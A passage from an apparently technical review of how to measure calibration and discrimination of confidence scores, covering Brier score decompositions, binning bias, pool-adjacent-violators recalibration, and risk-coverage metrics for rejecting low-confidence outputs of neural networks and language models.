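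Tasche constructs an example in which the formula fails. A lender has a 17-grade rating scale and a 1% default rate, and its ratings have an AUROC of 0.802. It then takes on different borrowers and expects 5% of them to default. Label shift could not have produced the distribution of their ratings. The formula gives these borrowers an average default probability of 6% instead of 5%, and an implied AUROC of 0.930, which would mean that the ratings had become much more informative for no apparent reason. Tasche prefers methods that choose the new probabilities to match both the expected default rate and the old AUROC, though these methods also rely on an assumption about borrowers whose outcomes nobody has seen.

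Under *covariate shift*, another kind of change, the scores stay calibrated but the AUROC may change. Suppose the system gets more hard questions, but outputs with confidence 0.98 are still right 98% of the time and those with confidence 0.58 are still right 58% of the time. If 65.8% of the outputs now have confidence 0.98, then 84.3% of all outputs are correct, score B is still calibrated, and its AUROC falls slightly to 0.840. In the label-shift example, 65.8% of the outputs also had confidence 0.98, but only 70% of all outputs were correct. The distribution of confidence scores is the same in both cases, so the only way to tell them apart is to check a sample of the new outputs for correctness.

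## Measuring calibration and discrimination from test data

The scores in the running example take at most two values each, so each value has a large group of outputs from which to calculate a success rate. Most real systems produce long decimals, so nearly every output has its own confidence value. Each group in Murphy's decomposition then contains a single output, with a success rate of 0 or 1. The formula still adds up, but its resolution term equals the uncertainty term, as it would for a perfect score, and its reliability term equals the whole Brier score. This happens even if the confidence values are random numbers. To get useful estimates, a researcher has to pool outputs with different confidence values, and the choice of groups affects the results.

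### What binning does

The usual method divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins, often 10 or 15 of equal width, and treats the outputs in each bin as a group. Plotting each bin's success rate against its average confidence gives a *reliability diagram*. The points of a calibrated score lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation, and those of an overconfident score lie below it. Score C takes only two values, so it needs no bins. Its diagram has one point at a confidence of 0.999 and a success rate of 0.98, just below the diagonal, and another at 0.95 and 0.58, far below it. A histogram under the diagram usually shows how many outputs have each confidence.

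The choice of bins can greatly change the diagram. In 2020, Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 equal bins, and got three very different diagrams. The one with ten bins had a sharp spike at a forecast of about 0.25, which they attributed to overfitting in a bin with few forecasts.

Wide bins hide differences between the outputs inside them. With ten equal bins, both of score C's values fall in the top bin, between 0.9 and 1. The average confidence there is 0.989 and the success rate is 0.90, so the reliability term is 0.0080 instead of 0.0277, and the resolution term is 0 instead of 0.0256. A researcher who used these bins would conclude that C can't separate correct outputs from wrong ones at all. The three terms also add up to 0.0980, although C's Brier score is 0.0921. The missing pieces are the two terms that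 Stephenson and colleagues identified, the variance of confidence within bins (0.0004) and twice its covariance with the outcomes (0.0063):

$$0.0980 + 0.0004 - 0.0063 = 0.0921 .$$

Their data were 4,928 forecasts of whether the tropical Pacific would be warmer than normal. When they used only a few bins, the three-term sum was up to 25% too high. They suggest adding the two extra terms to resolution, which made resolution much less sensitive to the number of bins.

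Binning can also hide a calibration error. Suppose half of a system's outputs have confidence 0.91 and are all correct, and the other half have confidence 0.99 and are correct 90% of the time. Each half is off by 0.09, so the ECE is 0.09. But if both halves share a bin, the average confidence and the success rate are both 0.95, and the ECE is 0.

### Bias in small groups

Narrow bins avoid these problems but contain few outputs, so their success rates vary by chance. If a group of $n_k$ outputs is perfectly calibrated at confidence $p_k$, its observed success rate still has a variance of $p_k(1-p_k)/n_k$. The reliability term squares the gap between the two, so its expected value is positive:

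$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\cdot\frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{n_k} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k p_k(1-p_k) .$$

The sum has one term per group, so the bias grows with the number of groups. With score B's two groups, the bias is only 0.0003. But if B's values differed slightly from output to output and a researcher sorted the 1,000 outputs into 100 bins of ten, the reliability term would average about 0.0064, even though B is calibrated. The same chance variation makes the bins look more different than they are, so the resolution term would average about 0.032 instead of 0.0256.

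*A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score* (Ferro and Fricker, 2012) shows that the standard estimates of reliability are too high on average and those of uncertainty too low, while estimates of resolution can be off in either direction. For a perfect score, for example, estimated resolution equals estimated uncertainty, so it is also too low. The paper proposes a correction that reduces these biases and proves that no decomposition can remove them entirely. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (Bröcker, 2011) shows that, in practice, the standard estimates are too optimistic about the score that recalibration could achieve. In the example with 100 bins, the Brier score after recalibration would appear to be about 0.058, but the best B can do is 0.0644.

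### Pooling adjacent violators

Dimitriadis and colleagues let the data choose the bins, on the assumption that the success rate never falls as confidence rises. They call their method CORP, for "consistent, optimally binned, reproducible" and the name of the algorithm it uses, *pool adjacent violators*. It works as follows:

1. Sort the outputs by confidence. Each output starts as its own group, except that outputs with equal confidence start together.
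2. Find two neighbouring groups where the one with lower confidence has the higher success rate. Merge them and compute the success rate of the merged group.
3. Repeat until the success rates never fall from one group to the next.
4. Replace each output's confidence with the success rate of its group.
5. Compute the Brier scores of the original confidence ($S$), the recalibrated confidence ($S_C$) and a constant equal to the base rate ($S_R$).

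As in Siegert's version of the decomposition, miscalibration is then $S - S_C$, discrimination is $S_R - S_C$ and uncertainty is $S_R$.

Eight outputs are enough to show the algorithm at work:

| Output | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Correct? | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Recalibrated | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |

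Output 2 is correct and output 3 is wrong, so they merge into a group with a success rate of 0.5. Outputs 6 and 7 merge for the same reason. Output 5 has a success rate of 1 but now comes just before a group with a rate of 0.5, so it joins that group and raises its rate to 2/3. Output 4 then joins too, which raises the rate to 0.75. The rates are now 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, in increasing order, so the algorithm stops.

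The original Brier score is 0.243. After recalibration the squared differences add up to 0.5 for outputs 2 and 3, 0.75 for outputs 4 to 7, and 0 for the other two, so $S_C = 1.25/8 = 0.156$. The base rate is 5/8, so $S_R = 0.625 \times 0.375 = 0.234$. Therefore

$$\text{miscalibration} = 0.087, \qquad \text{discrimination} = 0.078, \qquad \text{uncertainty} = 0.234 .$$

As issued, these confidence values are slightly worse than a constant, but their order contains information.

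The method doesn't require choosing bins, its terms always add up to the Brier score, and neither miscalibration nor discrimination can be negative. No other non-decreasing recalibration scores better on the same data under any proper scoring rule. If the success rates already rise with confidence, as they do for scores B, C and D, miscalibration and discrimination equal Murphy's reliability and resolution.

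Applying the method to the Niamey data revealed a real case similar to score C. The ensemble forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 of a constant forecast. Their discrimination was 0.044, higher than that of two of the three competing forecasts, but their miscalibration was 0.066.

### Why the fit makes the ROC curve concave

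The same merging also changes the ROC curve. The toy case has five correct outputs and three wrong ones, so as the acceptance threshold falls, the curve moves up 1/5 for each correct output and right 1/3 for each wrong one. It starts at (0, 0), goes up to (0, 1/5) for output 8, right to (1/3, 1/5) for output 7, and then up to (1/3, 4/5) for outputs 6, 5 and 4. The step to the right followed by the long rise makes a dent in the curve.

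After the merger, outputs 4 to 7 have the same confidence and a threshold accepts all or none of them. The curve therefore goes straight from (0, 1/5) to (1/3, 4/5), which cuts off the dent. In general, a group's segment has a slope of

$$\frac{\text{correct in group}}{\text{wrong in group}} \times \frac{\text{all wrong}}{\text{all correct}} ,$$

so groups with higher success rates have steeper segments. If success rates never fall as confidence rises, the slopes never increase from left to right, and the curve is concave. Pooling replaces each dent with a straight line and produces the *concave hull*, the smallest concave curve that is nowhere below the original.

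This raises the AUROC of the toy case from 0.667 to 0.800. Recalibration by a strictly increasing function would leave the AUROC unchanged, but pooling can change it because it creates ties. Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend using the concave curve to compare discrimination, since the original ROC curve of real data is almost never concave. With only eight outputs, however, most of the improvement could be due to chance.

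### What the method can miss

The method assumes that outputs with higher confidence are correct at least as often as those with lower confidence. Score E violates this assumption, because its outputs with confidence 0.98 are correct less often than those with 0.58. The algorithm therefore merges them all into one group with a success rate of 0.90. This gives a discrimination of 0, compared with 0.0256 in Murphy's decomposition, and a miscalibration of 0.134, compared with 0.16. Prati and Johari prove that neither term can exceed Murphy's, and warn that the miscalibration term leaves out part of this kind of error.

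Overfitting also remains, because the algorithm fits the success rates to the same outputs it scores them on. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026) gives an example from insurance in which the true miscalibration was 1.227. The difference between scores gave an estimate of 1.259, while the distance between the original and recalibrated predictions gave 0.993. The two formulas would agree if the data were unlimited.

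Dimitriadis and colleagues add a *consistency band* to the reliability diagram to show how much of a deviation could be due to chance. They simulate outcomes as if the forecasts were calibrated, draw the diagram for each simulation, and mark the range that contains 90% of the results at each forecast value. If the real curve goes well outside this band, chance is a poor explanation for the deviation.

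In *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, Dimitriadis and Puke (2026) test whether two forecasts differ in miscalibration or in discrimination. They recalibrate with a straight line, which is less flexible but less prone to overfitting. In one application, they compare three forecasts of the daily US stock market return that only one day in a hundred should fall below. The simplest forecast took this value from the previous 250 days. It was the only one to pass a calibration test, but it had the worst overall score and less than a third of the discrimination of the best forecast. Dimitriadis and Puke warn that banking rules based on calibration tests could favour a forecast that reacts slowly to a crisis.

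### Forecasts of solar flares

Dimitriadis and colleagues applied CORP to forecasts of whether a solar flare of class C1.0 or above (more than a millionth of a watt per square metre) would occur the next day. The forecasts covered 577 days in 2016 and 2017. Flares occurred on 30.3% of those days, so the uncertainty term is 0.211 for every forecast.

| Forecast | Source | Brier | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
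|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOAA | US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | 0.144 | 0.006 | 0.073 |
| SIDC | Royal Observatory of Belgium | 0.172 | 0.014 | 0.053 |
| ASSA | Korean Space Weather Agency | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0.035 |
| MCSTAT | Trinity College Dublin | 0.193 | 0.034 | 0.052 |

NOAA is best on every measure. ASSA is almost as well calibrated as NOAA but has less than half as much discrimination. MCSTAT has much more discrimination than ASSA but nearly five times as much miscalibration, and its Brier score is slightly worse. Recalibration would reverse their order, lowering MCSTAT's Brier score to about 0.16 and ASSA's only to about 0.18. MCSTAT and SIDC have nearly equal discrimination but different calibration, much like scores C and B.

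Even without recalibration, MCSTAT leads to smaller losses than ASSA for users who act when the forecast chance of a flare is above some threshold of up to about 30%. ASSA is better for thresholds above 50%. MCSTAT also has the better log score, because ASSA's is infinite as a result of giving zero probability at least once to an outcome that then happened.

With many forecasts, it is easier to plot each as a point, with miscalibration on the horizontal axis and discrimination on the vertical axis. The constant forecast is at the origin. Points on the same upward diagonal have equal Brier scores, and forecasts above the diagonal through the origin score better than the constant forecast. Score A is at the origin, B is directly above it, and C is at the same height as B but far enough to the right to fall just below that diagonal.

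Dimitriadis and colleagues drew such a plot for a contest to predict which of 1,103 families would be evicted from their homes. The organisers' benchmark models clustered near the origin, so in practice they were close to score A. In another comparison of many forecasts, AUROC was strongly associated with the discrimination term but only weakly with the Brier score. This is expected because applying a strictly increasing function to the probabilities changes neither AUROC nor the discrimination term. Dimitriadis and colleagues prefer the discrimination term because it shows how good the forecast would be after recalibration and avoids Hand's objection to AUROC.

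In *Calibration in Context*, Resin (2026) used the same kind of plot to re-examine Gupta and Ramdas's comparison of recalibration methods for image classifiers. They had compared the methods by calibration error alone. The method with the lowest error treated each class separately, sorting its predicted probabilities into bins and replacing them with the observed frequency in each bin. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, Resin found that this method cut miscalibration by more than 90%, but it also cut discrimination between classes by more than 80% and lowered accuracy from 77.5% to 48.3%. Isotonic regression, the non-decreasing fit that pooling produces, reduced miscalibration less but kept accuracy at 77.0%. A smoothed version that also made the class probabilities add up to one had the best Brier score.

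### Very confident errors

The ECE and the Brier score are averages, so they can be low even if a few errors are extremely overconfident. If one of the wrong outputs with confidence 0.58 under score B had a confidence of 0.999999 instead, the ECE would rise only from 0 to 0.0016 and the Brier score from 0.0644 to 0.0651. But a user who trusted that confidence would expect one error in a million such outputs, and this error occurred in a test of 1,000 outputs.

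Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, argue that the ECE treats equal gaps as equally serious when they aren't. If outputs with confidence 0.55 are right 50% of the time, errors are only slightly more common than stated. If outputs with confidence 0.95 are right 90% of the time, errors are twice as common as stated, but the gap is 0.05 in both cases. They propose the *calibrated size ratio*, which weights each error by how rare it should have been:

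$$\text{CSR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{wrong}} \frac{1}{1-p_i} .$$

A calibrated group of $n_k$ outputs with confidence $p$ has $n_k(1-p)$ errors, and each adds $1/(1-p)$ to the sum, so the group adds $n_k$. If every group is calibrated, the ratio is 1. A larger ratio $r$ means that a calibrated system would have needed $r$ times as many outputs to produce these errors. A calibrated system would need 16,000 outputs to produce score C's 16 errors at 0.999, and 1,680 to produce its 84 errors at 0.95, so C's ratio is $17{,}680/1{,}000 = 17.7$. The altered version of B has a ratio of about 1,001.

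Martin-Maroto and colleagues prove that for any test set containing at least one error, there is a way to assign confidence so that the ECE is below $1/n$ and the ratio is as large as one likes.

They also found the problem in practice. On 15 datasets, they checked whether the ratio for XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, was more than three standard deviations above 1. It was for 2 datasets before recalibration, 10 after isotonic recalibration, and none after Platt scaling, which fits a smooth S-shaped curve. The toy case shows why isotonic recalibration can cause this. Output 8 forms a group of its own, happens to be correct, and gets a recalibrated confidence of 1, so a later error at that confidence would make the ratio infinite. Pooling is therefore a good way to measure a score, but it is risky to use it to produce confidence values that people will rely on.

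A single wrong label in the test data can make the ratio enormous. The ratio can also be 1 for a miscalibrated score if overconfidence in some groups offsets underconfidence in others. Martin-Maroto and colleagues convert it into a "risk probability", but this is one minus the p-value of a test for calibration, not the probability that the score is overconfident. Because the ratio is 1 for every calibrated score, it can't show whether a score discriminates, so they recommend reporting a separate measure of discrimination.

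### Figures that distinguish scores A, B and C

| Score | ECE | AUROC | Brier | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.500 | 0.0900 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0.856 | 0.0644 | 0 | 0.0256 | 1 |
| C | 0.089 | 0.856 | 0.0921 | 0.0277 | 0.0256 | 17.7 |

A and B have the same ECE, B and C have the same AUROC, and A and C have nearly the same Brier score. Miscalibration and discrimination together distinguish all three. The ECE and the AUROC together would too, but they don't add up to an overall score, so a reader couldn't tell from them whether C is better or worse than a constant forecast.

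A reader who also has the base rate can calculate the uncertainty term and the Brier score. The number of outputs and a consistency band help the reader judge whether the differences could be due to chance. The size ratio, or a list of the most confident errors, shows failures that don't appear in the averages.

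## Rejecting low-confidence outputs: what experiments on neural networks found

A program that uses confidence scores to guard against errors usually follows a simple rule. It accepts every output with confidence of at least some threshold $\tau$ and rejects the rest, perhaps by sending them to a person. *Coverage* is the share of all outputs that it accepts. The *accepted-error rate*, which most papers call selective risk, is the share of wrong outputs among the accepted ones:

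$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\#\{i : p_i \ge \tau\}}{n}, \qquad \text{accepted-error rate} = \frac{\#\{i : p_i \ge \tau,\ y_i = 0\}}{\#\{i : p_i \ge \tau\}} .$$

Lowering the threshold raises coverage and, if the score discriminates, usually raises the accepted-error rate as well. Plotting the second against the first gives the *risk-coverage curve*. Here are some points on the curves for the running example, with random choice among outputs of equal confidence wherever the coverage splits a group:

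| Coverage | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| B and C | 2% | 2% | 6.4% | 8.3% | 10% |
| D | 5.4% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 10% |
| E | 18% | 12% | 10.9% | 10.4% | 10% |
| Perfect order | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5.3% | 10% |

Rejecting outputs by score A never lowers the error rate among those accepted. Scores B and C rank the outputs in the same order, so they have the same curve of error rate against coverage. At 80% coverage, both have an error rate of 2% among accepted outputs, with a threshold of 0.9 for B and 0.99 for C. But C gives those outputs a confidence of 0.999, which implies an error rate of 0.1%, a twentieth of the actual rate.

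This matters to anyone who sets the threshold from the confidence values alone. Suppose a user wants at most 2% errors among the accepted outputs. C's average confidence over all 1,000 outputs is 0.989, so the user would expect about 1.1% errors and accept everything, but 10% of the outputs would be wrong. A user who measures the error rate among accepted outputs on a checked sample avoids this mistake and does equally well with B and C.

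### The distance from a perfect order

The last row of the table shows the best a score could do, by ranking every correct output above every wrong one. For a system with accuracy $a$, the accepted-error rate at coverage $c$ is then 0 up to $c = a$ and $1 - a/c$ beyond it. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) uses this *perfect-ordering bound* as its benchmark and calls the distance from it the selective classification gap. At 80% coverage the gap is 10 percentage points for A, 2 for B and 5.4 for D. At 95% coverage D is almost at the bound.

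They trace the gap to five causes:

1. Noise: the information in the input doesn't settle the right answer, so even the best possible classifier makes mistakes.
2. Approximation error: the model is less accurate than that classifier, for example because it is too small.
3. Ranking error: the score puts outputs in the wrong order.
4. Sampling error: a finite test set gives an inexact estimate of the gap. This shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.
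5. Everything else, mainly imperfect training and differences between the test data and the data the system meets later.

The ranking error has an exact definition. As before, let $Q$ be the chance that an output is correct, given everything available about it. Let $A_c$ be the outputs that the score accepts at coverage $c$, and $A_c^{*}$ the equally large set with the highest values of $Q$. Then

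$$\text{ranking error} = E[Q \mid A_c^{*}] - E[Q \mid A_c] .$$

If score B contains all the information available about the outputs, the best selection at 80% coverage is correct 98% of the time. In that case, 8 of the 10 points in A's gap are ranking error, which a better score could remove. The other 2 points would remain under any score and account for all of B's gap.

Rabanser and Papernot state a theorem that the five terms together are at least as large as the gap. The terms are more useful as a checklist of possible causes than as a numerical breakdown of the gap. Noise and approximation error, as described above, already add up to the accepted-error rate, which can't be smaller than the gap, so the bound is loose. The paper's formula for approximation error also differs from its description in words, and with that formula the theorem can fail. Suppose that every question has a 30%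 chance of having the answer "yes" and a model always answers "yes". At 30% coverage its gap is 0.7, but the formulas give 0.3 for noise and zero for approximation and ranking. The definition of ranking error, the term relevant to calibration, doesn't have this problem.

### When recalibration changes the order

A strictly increasing recalibration does not change the ranking error, because at any given coverage the rule accepts the same outputs as before. Histogram binning, which gives all the outputs in a bin the same confidence, can make the ranking worse by creating ties. Rabanser and Papernot advise against using it to decide which outputs to reject.

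*Temperature scaling*, the most common method for neural networks, is less simple. A classifier network computes a raw score $z_j$ for each class, and a function called softmax turns these into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same positive number $T$ first. A $T$ above 1 makes the network less confident, and one below 1 makes it more confident. The predicted class stays the same, and its probability becomes

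$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j} r_j^{1/T}} ,$$

where the sum runs over the other classes and $r_j$ is the original probability of class $j$ divided by that of the predicted class. With two classes there is only one ratio, so the output with the smaller ratio has the higher confidence at every temperature. With three or more classes, two outputs can change places.

Rabanser and Papernot give an example with three classes. In one output, the other two classes each have 0.37 times the probability of the top class. In another, they have 0.90 and 0.05 times its probability. The first output has the higher confidence at temperature $T = 1$ (0.576 against 0.512), but the second has the higher confidence at $T = 3$ (0.428 against 0.411). Raising the temperature moves every ratio towards 1, and the ratio of 0.90 was already close to 1, so the second output loses less confidence.

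They argue that such swaps are rare because two outputs tie only at isolated temperatures. This isn't convincing, since two outputs swap whenever they tie at a temperature between 1 and the chosen $T$. Experiments are needed to show how much the swaps matter.

### Calibration error and the gap on CIFAR-100

Rabanser and Papernot trained three networks of increasing size on CIFAR-100 and compared four ways of producing a confidence score. The first was the plain softmax probability of the predicted class, and the second was the same probability after temperature scaling. The third was *self-adaptive training*, which adjusts the labels of uncertain examples as the network learns. The fourth was an *ensemble*, which averages the predictions of five separately trained networks. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis that includes the same work, gives these results,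 with the gap averaged over all levels of coverage:

| Network | Measure | Plain softmax | Temperature scaling | Self-adaptive training | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | Gap | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.081 | 0.065 |
| | ECE | 0.142 | 0.008 | 0.116 | 0.019 |
| ResNet-18 | Gap | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| | ECE | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | Gap | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
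| | ECE | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.030 |

The contrast is clearest in the small network, where temperature scaling removed about 94% of the calibration error but only about 1% of the gap. Self-adaptive training left the network badly calibrated but reduced the gap more than temperature scaling did. The ensemble reduced both the calibration error and the gap, though some of its advantage may come from making fewer mistakes, because the size of the gap also depends on accuracy.

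Rabanser and Papernot also tested whether the networks' activations contained information about errors that their confidence scores left out. They trained a small second network to predict the first network's errors from the activations in its next-to-last layer, and compared its squared error with that of the confidence score. On CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, the second network gained almost no advantage during training. On CIFAR-100 and a dataset of photographs of 196 types of car, it gained a large advantage over plain softmax. Miscalibration alone could produce such an advantage, because the comparison is between two Brier scores. But the second network also gained an advantage over the temperature-scaled scores, which suggests that the activations contained more information about errors than the scores did. Ensembles left little room for improvement on any of the three datasets.

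The gap also grew when the pictures were corrupted. Rabanser's thesis reports a gap of 0.004 for a CIFAR-10 network on clean pictures and 0.106 on those with the heaviest noise, blur, fog and similar damage. The network made more errors on the damaged pictures, and low confidence was a less reliable sign of which ones it got wrong.

### Can calibration make errors harder to find?

Three years earlier, a stronger claim had attracted attention. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2022), found that popular calibration methods were often useless or harmful for detecting a network's errors. Most of these methods change how the network trains. *Mixup* trains it on blends of two pictures with blended labels. *Label smoothing* replaces the target probability of 1 for the right class with something slightly lower. *Focal loss* gives less weight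 to examples that the network already classifies with high confidence. The AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones fell in every case:

| Training method | ResNet110 on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.908 | 0.859 |
| Mixup | 0.869 | 0.857 |
| Label smoothing | 0.819 | 0.851 |
| Focal loss | 0.907 | 0.848 |

The methods did improve calibration. On CIFAR-10, mixup reduced the ECE of ResNet110 from 0.041 to 0.030, and focal loss reduced it to 0.016. The drop in AUROC ranged from 9 percentage points for label smoothing on CIFAR-10 to almost nothing for focal loss on the same network.

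Zhu and colleagues explain that these methods do harm because they lower the network's confidence in general, including its confidence in correct answers, which erases some of the difference in confidence between easy and hard pictures. Measurements during training fit this explanation. Mixup and label smoothing improved the overall ECE but made the network underconfident on the pictures it classified correctly. Label smoothing also made the confidence values of correct and wrong answers overlap more.

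The results don't establish a general trade-off, as Zhu and colleagues note, and their method is a counterexample. It averages the network's weights over the later part of training and also trains the network to be robust to small changes in those weights. On the same ResNet110, it cut the ECE from 0.041 to 0.005 and raised the AUROC from 0.908 to 0.938.

A year later, *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023), a study of 523 ImageNet classifiers, reported that temperature scaling could improve selective prediction. This seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues, who had found that temperature scaling was slightly harmful and barely helped even when they chose the temperature using the test data.

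Rabanser and Papernot reconcile the two findings by looking at how each method changes the order of the outputs. Label smoothing and mixup produce a different network, which may order its outputs much worse. Temperature scaling keeps the same network and can reorder its outputs only through the scores of the lower-ranked classes, so it may help or hurt slightly. In their CIFAR-100 results, temperature scaling changed the gap by at most 0.001 in either direction. Galil and colleagues may have seen a benefit because ImageNet's 1,000 classes allow more reordering than the 10 or 100 in the CIFAR datasets.

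### Networks that stop early

*Early-exit networks* have extra classifiers attached to their intermediate layers, and they apply the accept-or-reject rule to save computation. If an early classifier is confident enough, the network returns that classifier's answer and stops; otherwise it runs the next layers. Several researchers had tried to improve these networks by calibrating the intermediate classifiers.

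Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025) tested that approach in *Failure Prediction Is a Better Performance Proxy for Early-Exit Networks Than Calibration*. They calibrated each classifier with temperature scaling, then multiplied its temperature by 0.3 to make it overconfident or by 3 to make it underconfident. The overconfident network had a much higher calibration error than the calibrated one but was more accurate for the same amount of computation.

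In a second experiment, the researchers replaced each confidence value with a strictly increasing function of it, which kept the pictures in the same order. Calibration again became much worse, but all three versions had almost identical accuracy at every level of computation. The difference in the first experiment therefore came from reordering. One of their examples suggests how a low temperature could help. The first picture has class probabilities of 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05, and the second has 0.40 for the predicted class and 0.20 for each of three others. The first starts with higher confidence, but at a temperature of 0.3 the confidences become 0.594 and 0.771, so the second picture, whose predicted class has a larger lead over the next most likely class, now ranks higher.

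These results depend on how the researchers set the thresholds. For each version of the network, they chose thresholds that made a fixed share of the pictures exit at each classifier, so only the order of the confidence values could affect the results. A designer who instead set the threshold at a confidence of 0.9 would get different behaviour from each of the three versions.

Kubaty and colleagues propose replacing calibration error with an adapted AUROC. It counts stopping as the right decision if the current classifier is correct or if all later classifiers would be wrong, because continuing would then waste computation. This measure was highest for the overconfident network in the first experiment and equal for all three versions in the second.

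### Discriminate first, calibrate afterwards

If calibration is easy to repair and the order of the outputs is not, training should concentrate on the order. Training usually stops when the loss on held-out data is lowest, but that loss includes both calibration error and refinement error. *Rethinking Early Stopping* tracked the two errors separately while a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They were lowest at different points in training, and the network with the lowest total loss had the lowest value of neither error. The paper therefore recommends stopping when refinement error is lowest and calibrating afterwards. It estimates refinement error by fitting a temperature after every pass through the training data and measuring the loss that remains. Stopping this way gave a lower final loss on several kinds of data and network.

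Refinement error in that paper concerns the probabilities of all the classes, so it falls when the network becomes more accurate as well as when its confidence becomes more informative. But Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising late in the training of a ResNet110 while the AUROC of the confidence score fell. Someone who needs to detect errors should therefore check that AUROC separately.

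A large comparison of classifiers for tabular data supports the same order of priorities. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (Manokhin, 2026) ranks 21 methods on 30 yes-or-no prediction tasks by AUROC and by a test statistic for calibration. This is the ordinary AUROC, which measures how well a method separates the two classes. One of the methods always predicts the base rate, like score A, and it had the best average rank for calibration and the worst for AUROC. XGBoost had above-average discrimination but was significantly miscalibrated in 97% of the tests.

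Recalibrating XGBoost with a method called Venn-Abers improved its average log score by more than 10% and cut its calibration statistic from 8.70 to 1.26, while its AUROC fell by only 0.6%. The same method made the log score and the Brier score about 2% worse for CatBoost, a similar model that was already fairly well calibrated. Recalibration adds some error because it estimates its correction from limited data, and a model with little miscalibration has little to gain from it.

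Manokhin acknowledges that the paper's calibration statistic can miss errors that cancel out, because it mainly tests mean calibration. A good rank on this statistic is therefore weaker evidence of good calibration than a low reliability term would be.

### Comparing systems with different accuracy

AUROC compares confidence scores fairly when they apply to the same set of outputs, but many methods for improving confidence scores also change the outputs. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) points out that each such method then has its own set of errors to detect. If a method makes the classifier worse by adding errors that are easy to spot, its AUROC goes up.

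Suppose a change to the system in the running example turns 100 of the correct outputs with confidence 0.98 into errors with confidence 0.05. The error rate doubles to 20%. The new errors rank below all other outputs, so the AUROC of score B rises from 0.856 to 0.924, even though the accepted-error rate at 80% coverage rises from 2% to 7.3%.

Jaeger and colleagues recommend the *area under the risk-coverage curve* (AURC), the error rate among accepted outputs averaged over all levels of coverage. A system can lower its AURC by making fewer errors or by more reliably giving its errors lower confidence than its correct outputs. They used AURC to compare confidence scores from four research communities that had rarely tested their methods against one another, and the plain softmax probability did best overall.

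AURC doesn't show how much of a result comes from ranking. The *excess AURC* is the AURC minus that of a perfect ranking, $e + (1-e)\ln(1-e)$, where $e$ is the error rate. It equals the gap averaged over coverage, the measure in the CIFAR-100 table. The excess still depends on accuracy, although the subtraction was meant to remove that effect. A constant confidence score has an AURC of $e$, so its excess is $-(1-e)\ln(1-e)$. That is 0.095 for a system that is wrong 10% of the time and 0.020 for one that is wrong 2% of the time, even though the confidence scores are equally useless.

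One of Rabanser and Papernot's results looks different in this light. They tested two sizes of Gemma 3, a language model from Google, on multiple-choice questions and concluded that greater capacity reduces the gap:

| Questions | Model size (parameters) | Accuracy | Excess AURC | Excess of a constant score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 billion | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.324 | 0.35 |
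| ARC-Challenge | 12 billion | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.257 | 0.35 |
| MMLU | 4 billion | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.308 | 0.35 |
| MMLU | 12 billion | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.219 | 0.37 |

The last two columns follow from the accuracies and the formula above. Relative to a constant score, the larger model's confidence ranked its answers no better than the smaller model's did. The larger model's gap was smaller because it made fewer mistakes.

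Differences in error rate do not explain the harm that Zhu and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. The difference between their AURC and excess AURC figures implies that the networks with standard training, mixup and label smoothing all had error rates of about 6%, but AURC was 0.0099 with standard training, 0.0151 with mixup and 0.0245 with label smoothing.

In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024), Traub, Bungert and colleagues found a further fault in AURC, which some of them had recommended two years earlier. AURC gives very large weight to errors made with the highest confidence. At low coverage the rule accepts few outputs, so a single error is a large share of them. In a set of 1,000 outputs ranked from most to least confident, an error in first place adds almost 11 times as much to AURC as an error in 500th place.

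Traub and colleagues' alternative divides the number of accepted errors by the total number of outputs, instead of by the number accepted. Averaging this ratio over coverage gives the *area under the generalized risk-coverage curve* (AUGRC). Among 1,000 outputs ranked by confidence, an error in first place then counts only about twice as much as one in 500th place. They interpret AUGRC as the average risk that an error goes undetected.

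A short calculation connects it to the AUROC. The rule accepts a given error at every coverage large enough to include it, so the share of coverage levels at which it gets through equals the share of outputs ranked below it, with ties counting one half. For a random error, that share averages $(1-e)(1-\text{AUROC})$ from correct outputs and $e/2$ from other errors. Therefore

$$\text{AUGRC} = e(1-e)(1-\text{AUROC}) + \tfrac12 e^2 .$$

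For a fixed error rate, AUGRC ranks scores exactly as the AUROC does. Between systems, it also counts the additional errors:

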